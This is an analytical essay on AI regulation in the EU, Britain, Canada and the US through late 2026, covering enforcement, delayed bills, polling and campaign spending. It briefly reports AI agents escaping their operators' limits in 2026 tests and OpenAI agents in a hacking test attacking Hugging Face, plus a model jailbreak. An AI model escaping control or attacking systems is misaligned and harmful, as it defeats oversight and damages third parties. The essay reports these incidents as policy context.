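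The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. They promise to write a framework for managing severe risks and, before releasing each model, to send the AI Office a report that describes the tests and explains why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

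The Code also gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Unlike California's law, the Code covers the theft of a model's weights even if the theft has hurt nobody.

Developers still decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did under the promises they made in Seoul, but a regulator can now reject their reasoning. The public sees much less than the regulator, because developers send their model reports to the AI Office but must publish summaries only in some cases.

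Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral signed even though it had asked for a pause in the same month.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission gained powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can investigate companies, order changes and impose fines. It can also cut off a company's access to the EU market, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, carried by KIRO 7. The AI Office added 38 staff for this work and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

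On 29 August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. Some developers, including makers of the most advanced models, had to answer questions about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data, because they had not published the required summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

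Accounts of the requests differ. The Arabic news site Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. The law-firm article on Mondaq is more specific about who received which questions, so its account is probably correct. A request is an early step and does not mean the Commission has found a breach. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

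Some of the 30 companies may not be late, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

Deciding whether to fine a large American developer will be harder. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price." Researchers and civil-society groups had just sent a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By early December, four of those months had passed.

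### Britain's promised bill

The Labour Party promised before the July 2024 election to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new Labour government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" but did not list a bill to do so. In November, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. He planned to make companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give UK AISI more independence from ministers.

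In February 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers had held the bill back to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid deterring AI companies. In June, after a long fight with the House of Lords over how developers use artists' work, Kyle decided to prepare a larger bill that would also deal with copyright. This delayed the bill until at least the next session of Parliament.

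By September 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and an AI minister in the cabinet, Kanishka Narayan. AI agents had escaped their operators' limits in several tests that summer, including one at UK AISI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, described these incidents and the government's response. The response included £115 million for biosecurity and for a team to handle incidents with AI agents, advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, and a bill on cybersecurity, but not the promised law on powerful models.

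A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to stop the release. The committee wanted a single AI regulator and stricter duties for riskier systems. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* adds that the committee proposed prohibitions, including one on developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation.

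The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, thought the gap was smaller. It told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation."

Ministers were due to reply by 14 November. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, published three days later, still describe the reply as expected, and it is unconfirmed whether the government has answered. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had already complained about the government's lack of urgency and "wait and see" approach, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*.

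The House of Commons committee on business and science also wants a bill, with a regulator that could pause dangerous training and prohibit a release. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards, including no duty to report incidents and no protection for whistleblowers. The committee thinks that businesses, especially small ones, will adopt AI more readily if they trust the safeguards, and that Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad, which would suit ministers who care about growth.

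### The amendment to the cyber bill

British ministers have so far chosen to amend an existing bill. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary." He compared the present to 1833, when Parliament appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills because nobody had enforced earlier laws on child labour. The comparison is awkward for him because those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent, whereas UK AISI can examine only what developers agree to show it.

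Even that access is fragile, and the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that UK AISI had only just resumed its tests. A British law could have kept the untested models off the British market, though it could not have forced American companies to disobey their own government.

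The UK government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and to prevent more of them. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the radio station LBC, thinks it does too little. He says it lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone lost control of an AI agent, but leaves companies free to keep near misses to themselves. Miller runs a company that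 monitors AI agents and would gain from stricter rules, but his reading is closer to the government's description. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and it was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even in its strongest form, the bill would mostly help officials learn from incidents. Kyle had wanted to legally require developers to let the government test their models first.

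Burnham spoke on 30 November of the "huge risks" of frontier AI, in remarks his office released before he appeared at a parliamentary committee. He said elected governments must shape the technology, and he plans to raise it during Britain's G20 presidency next year, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He is more willing to sponsor rules than ministers were in 2025. But his government has yet to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

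### Canada's lapsed bill and what followed

Canada tried to legislate earlier than Britain. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a privacy bill. The act would have applied to "high-impact" AI systems. Companies would have had to assess whether a system might injure people or treat them unfairly, reduce those risks, keep records, publish a plain description of the system and tell the minister if it was likely to cause serious harm. The minister could have ordered an audit or told a company to stop using a system. Fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

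The government had left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell whether the act covered them. Critics also objected that the minister in charge of promoting industry would enforce it. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that listed the kinds of system it considered high-impact, such as those used in hiring, and added duties for general-purpose models. A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill when Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and ended the parliamentary session. The bill lapsed, along with all other unfinished government bills.

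The Canadian bill died two weeks before Trump revoked Biden's order, though the revocation may have made a revival less likely. Mark Carney's government, which took office that spring, did not reintroduce the bill. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada had overemphasized warnings and regulation, and noted that the United States and China did not want to accept limits.

A year later the government returned to some of the same harms with two narrower bills. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require the companies behind large AI chatbots to act "responsibly". They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for users who talk about suicide or violence. Mondaq's *Canada Proposes Major Reforms To Federal Laws Governing Privacy, AI Chatbots* explains that which chatbots the bill covers will depend on regulations the government has not written.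 Companies therefore face much the same uncertainty as in 2022.

Bill C-36, introduced five days later, is a privacy bill. It would require organisations to be open about using automated systems to make significant decisions about people, according to CityNews' *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies* (2026). The maximum fine would again be C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue.

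A new regulator would enforce both laws, but officials expect to need 18 months to set it up. If Parliament passed the bills in January 2027, the regulator would be ready in about July 2028. Speaking about chatbots and mental health, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian nonprofit on AI safety, called C-34 "an important first step" in Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*. Published accounts of the two bills mention no duty to test whether a model could help with weapons or escape human control.

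Canada relies on research and diplomacy to address those dangers. It is putting C$150 million into LawZero, the nonprofit through which Yoshua Bengio is trying to build safer AI. On 3 December, Solomon said the world urgently needed a "global technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors the international financial system, but he would not say whether anyone had agreed to create it. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he also gave Canada's AI safety institute C$2 million for research on cyber defence. The government plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026).

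### How enacted law compared with proposals

| Measure | Sponsor | Stage by January 2025 | Stated reason for retreat | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Commission, European Parliament and member governments | Enacted | No retreat | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU duties on high-risk systems | The same | Enacted | Unfinished standards and the cost to business | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
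| EU AI Liability Directive | Commission | Proposed | No prospect of agreement | Withdrawn |
| British law on powerful models | Labour government | Promised, with no text | Plans for a wider bill that included copyright | No bill; a narrower clause in the cyber bill |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Liberal government | In committee | None at first, since the session ended; later, too much emphasis on regulation | Lapsed; narrower bills since June 2026 |

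Governments outside the United States also turned from safety to innovation, but they had their own reasons. Canada's AI bill failed because of a domestic political crisis, and European companies had been complaining about the AI Act for years. The evidence of American influence is clearest in Britain, but even there it comes from what unnamed Labour politicians told a newspaper.

All the proposals that were unfinished in January 2025 failed, while both sets of enacted duties survived, though one was delayed. The two EU cases, the liability directive and the AI Act, make the fairest comparison because the same Commission handled both under the same pressure from industry. The Commission could withdraw the directive on its own, but delaying the Act's high-risk duties required the European Parliament and a large majority of governments to agree by a fixed date.

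This exaggerates the protection a statute gives, for two reasons. Proposals with strong support are more likely to become law, and the liability directive never had much support. The EU is also unusually slow to change its laws. A British government with a majority could repeal an AI act within months, so a statute passed there in 2024 might not have lasted as long.

### Whether delay helps or empties the rules

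Supporters of the Omnibus argue that companies comply better when they know what to do. A small company that makes exam-marking software would have had to design its checks in 2026 without the standards, and might have had to redo them when the standards came out. Some national authorities responsible for enforcing the rules were not ready either. The Commission has also tried to reduce duplication. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office oversees both, so the company does not deal with a different regulator in every country.

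The rules for general-purpose models give this argument some support. The Commission published guidelines and a template for the training summary only days before the duties began, and companies could fairly complain that this was too late. Once they had the Code, most of the leading developers signed it.

But under the same rules, more than 30 providers had still not published their training summaries after a year in which nobody could enforce that duty. Most of them probably ignored it because they faced no penalty. This gives little reason to expect companies to use the extra 16 months to prepare for the high-risk rules.

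The delay also exempts some products indefinitely. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless the maker later changes the design significantly. Under the original timetable, a program for ranking job applicants first sold in March 2027 would have had to meet every requirement. Now its maker can keep selling it after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. Software companies often change their products, so many exemptions will be short. But the rule gives a company a reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even if the new design would be fairer to applicants.

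## Why some proposals kept or regained sponsors

European companies eventually won a delay to the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems but not to those on general-purpose models, so business pressure can't fully explain which proposals kept their sponsors. Trump's return to office can't fully explain it either, because Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before the 2024 election and Canada's bill lapsed two weeks before the inauguration.

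Four other factors may explain why some proposals kept or regained sponsors: the justification sponsors gave, how close the proposal had come to becoming law, incidents that frightened officials, and elections and the money spent on them. Most cases fit more than one explanation, so the most useful evidence comes from pairs of mostly similar proposals that had different outcomes.

### Security as a justification

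Biden's Order 14110 included compulsory reports on large training runs and screening of DNA orders. His administration could defend both on national security grounds, and Congress had enacted neither. The Trump administration brought back DNA screening but not the compulsory reports.

The difference probably has more to do with who bears the burden. DNA suppliers and university laboratories bear the cost of screening, whereas compulsory reporting would have burdened the few companies Trump was counting on to keep America ahead. The Diffusion Rule had a similar weakness.

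Abiri argues that an appeal to security can also work against regulation, because politicians who treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival find it very hard to accept a rule that might slow the leading companies. Those companies know this, and in their advice on the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI asked for measures to strengthen national security and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

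The security justification explains some other cases better. It gave officials in an administration hostile to "AI safety" a reason to keep testing models for dangerous capabilities. But the EU kept its requirements for general-purpose models without any new justification, and California passed SB 53 without presenting it as a defence measure.

### Whether the argument changes minds

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people a safety, security or competition argument for the same AI rule and compared the groups' support for it, though several studies come close.

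GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment from about 2018 in which some Americans read a short article about an AI arms race with China. One version called for heavy investment to stay ahead, and two others warned of a catastrophic war. Participants then rated two policies: more spending on military AI, and cooperation with China, which could include common safety standards. The articles had little effect, except that one warning, which quoted Elon Musk, cut agreement with military spending by 27%.

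Legislators may respond differently from voters. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received background on the think tank. Engagement with the emails was 34% higher for stories than for the control group, and 28% higher for expert information. Ethical and economic framings worked equally well. But engaging with an email takes far less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

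Framing can also reduce support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Those who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation.

The largest experiment varied the rules rather than the arguments for them. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Participants chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%, a gap of about 12 percentage points. The other two features made only about a quarter as much difference.

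Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest, and it didn't depend on whether people were left-wing or right-wing. The preference was weaker among well-paid, highly educated managers and professionals, who are probably more like the people who write policy.

The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found more support for safety testing than for national-security testing (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, against 59% for federal national-security testing. Among Republicans, safety testing led by 72% to 65%. These results would be surprising if voters cared mainly about security. The questions differed in other ways, such as whether the tests were mandatory, so the gap may not come from the word "safety". But the poll gives advocates little reason to avoid the word with Republican voters.

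Competition with China is a weaker argument with voters than politicians often assume. In an April poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead (Swartz 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters that October, 52% wanted to pause advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, and 32% wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China (UA.News, *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*). But among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 27% wanted a pause and nearly 55% wanted to continue.

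### How close a proposal had come to being law

Legal form is a better guide to which proposals survived in 2025. The EU's liability directive and Biden's reporting duty, each of which a single office could cancel, were both cancelled, while the AI Act and SB 53 survived.

In two American cases, legal status did not determine whether a proposal survived. US AISI kept testing models even though Congress had never established it by statute. The Diffusion Rule should have been harder to drop than Biden's executive order because it was a published regulation, but officials declined to enforce it. A regulation has little effect if the agency responsible for it opposes it and nobody makes the agency enforce it.

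Legal form also can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047, since both were bills by Senator Scott Wiener that had passed the same legislature. No incident like those of 2026 had occurred in between. The federal retreat may also have helped, since Newsom could present California as filling a gap, but none of the four explanations fits this case well. The simplest explanation is that SB 53 succeeded because Wiener had dropped the strictest duties, which was the main difference between the two bills.

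### What followed the incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted partners, who would use its hacking skills for defence. By 16 May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had cited a New York Times report that Trump, who had favoured light regulation, was considering government oversight of new models. He signed Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable ten days later.

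Concern about the models led officials to take up the subject but did not determine what they would do. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch, an economic adviser, kept pushing for terms that industry would prefer.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In September, Axios also reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach.

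Hawley's inquiry was plainly a response to the attack. Most other measures are less clearly linked to it, because much of the work on them had begun earlier.

| Measure | What had just happened | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, 2 June | Anthropic had restricted Mythos | Circumstantial: the order's tests cover only hacking |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable, 12 June | Officials had learned of a jailbreak | Strong: officials raised the jailbreak with Anthropic |
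| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Partial: a sponsor cited an escape, but the draft dates from 4 June |
| American guidance on control incidents, 16 October | Several companies had disclosed escapes | Partial: the subject fits, but the work goes back to the 2025 Action Plan |
| Amendment to Britain's cyber bill, 19 October | The same escapes | Strong: ministers wanted to learn how such incidents happen |
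| DNA screening policy, 5 November | The same escapes | None: Trump had ordered a new policy in May 2025 |

The FRONTIER Act is a good example of what Kingdon described. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a text ready before the attack gave their colleagues a vivid reason to support it.

There is some direct evidence that the story of the Hugging Face attack persuades people. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August, in which participants turned a dial to show their reaction to a message. In the first round, warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei about catastrophic risk worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In the second, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of the attack, and both groups found the risk much more plausible. Most participants had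 not heard of the attack.

The researchers didn't assign people to the two scripts at random, and they changed other parts of the message too. The participants had already supported the proposed rules in the first round, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the story seems to have increased belief in the danger more than support for regulation.

Two attempts at chip controls make a closer comparison because their justification and legal route were much the same. In December 2025 and again in December 2026, legislators tried to add controls aimed at China to the annual defence bill. The first attempt failed after Nvidia lobbied against it, and the second was close to succeeding.

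Nvidia's standing had fallen in the meantime. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, was working for China. She had been an executive at one of Nvidia's major customers. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him eleven days later after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues write that his return strengthened the push for the bills. But Democrats had also just won control of Congress, and a House committee had approved one of the bills in March, so the scandal was probably only part of the cause.

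The EU's duties, SB 53 and the compulsory testing bill from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all came before Mythos, so incidents can't explain them. Incidents have also led to less legislation than one might expect. Trump responded to the summer's escapes with a voluntary accord, and Britain still has no bill on powerful models.

### The November elections

The 2024 election led to the revocation of Biden's order, which a Democratic president would probably have kept. The effect of the 2026 election is harder to judge.

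Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. In a Quinnipiac University poll a month earlier, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

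Much of the anger behind these figures was about data centres, so they make AI look like a more decisive issue than it was. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers. In their August poll of 1,000 adults, 28% raised environmental damage when asked about their opposition and 10% raised utility bills, while only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Votes against data centres are therefore weak evidence of support for testing frontier models.

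The same researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This may mean the issue won votes for Democrats. But some voters may have turned against data centres because Trump promoted them.

Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, thought her party had chosen the wrong argument, telling Politico that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026).

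### Campaign money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic and people connected to it. Brad Carson, who had welcomed CAISI's new name in 2025, helped found Public First.

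Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Its higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

The networks also avoided most of the races that would have tested their power. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of their federal filings that The Intercept published days before the election. By then, the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

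Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in June. The group spent $8 million on the race, but Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, so the side with less AI money won. Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and another large donor, Ron Conway, later said he would not give again.

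The Bores race did not scare all legislators away from AI rules, if it was meant to. About a month later, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act. Sponsoring it was less risky than taking Bores's position had been, because the bill would override some state laws and a single national standard was one of the industry's main demands.

The election has already affected that bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it to override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and require audits of systems that help build their successors. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. With a Democratic majority coming, she needs his help less in the House, though she will still need Republicans in the Senate.

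Other legislators are trying to keep the subject bipartisan. In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. They plan to write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, to investigate the cause and advise Congress.

AI rules could still lose some of their sponsors to partisanship. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan and asks whether it will stay that way. A Republican who supports safety testing may be reluctant to vote for it if it is part of a Democratic campaign against Trump and his donors.

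### How the explanations compare

| Case | Justification | Legal form | Incidents | Elections and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, ended in 2025 | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Diffusion Rule, dropped | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits in part |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, kept | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
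| SB 53, signed after SB 1047's veto | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| American model testing, kept | Fits | Does not fit | Fits after April 2026 | Does not fit |
| DNA screening, revived | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Voluntary review under Order 14409 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced and then revised | Fits in part | Does not fit | Fits in part | Fits |
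| Chip bills of 2026 | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits in part |

Legal form explains the 2025 cases best, when the question was mostly which proposals would survive, but it can't explain why anyone would take up a proposal again. Incidents explain the 2026 cases better, especially for measures the executive could take alone, such as guidance and orders. Security was a rationale for most of the American proposals that succeeded, but also for the reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule, which failed, so it may be close to necessary in Washington but not sufficient.

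Officials and legislators tended to drop or weaken measures that burdened American AI companies, which helps account for several cases that the four explanations don't fit well. The chip measures are the main exception, because they would reduce Nvidia's sales. Legislators agreed to them only after the company's political position had weakened.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that AI policy might change through "punctuated equilibria", long quiet periods broken by short bursts of legislation. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones took the term from biology and applied it to American government in the 1990s.

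In their theory, a small circle of officials, specialists and interest groups usually controls policy on a subject and makes only minor changes. Other politicians leave the subject alone because they can attend to only a few things at once. A crisis or a new way of seeing the subject can draw them in. They may then take it to other committees or agencies where the old circle has less influence, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

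Steady persuasion would look different. Advocates would win over more of the public each year, and governments would adopt stronger rules as support grew.

Most Americans already wanted rules for AI before the incidents of 2026, while the Trump administration was removing them. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, published before those incidents, Vigers and Lall reported a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Swartz reports majorities for stricter rules in both March 2025 and April 2026.

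But few of them cared enough to make politicians act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome. In early 2026, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than any other's over the previous year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). The think tank ITIF, in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), called the survey Democratic Party messaging, but a campaigner would be unlikely to invent such a low ranking. By November, AI and data centres were influencing more than half of voters. The two polls asked different questions, but attention grew much faster than support.

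This pattern fits punctuated equilibrium better than steady persuasion, at least in Washington. Punctuated equilibrium fits the states less well, because their legislators have built on one another's bills. In the EU, most of the changes since 2024 have followed a timetable already in the AI Act.

Even in Washington, Baumgartner and Jones's theory fits the burst of attention better than it fits the law, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. They argue that institutions that make change difficult also make it larger when it comes, because pressure builds while nothing passes. The American system does make change difficult. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican senators. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take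 at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.
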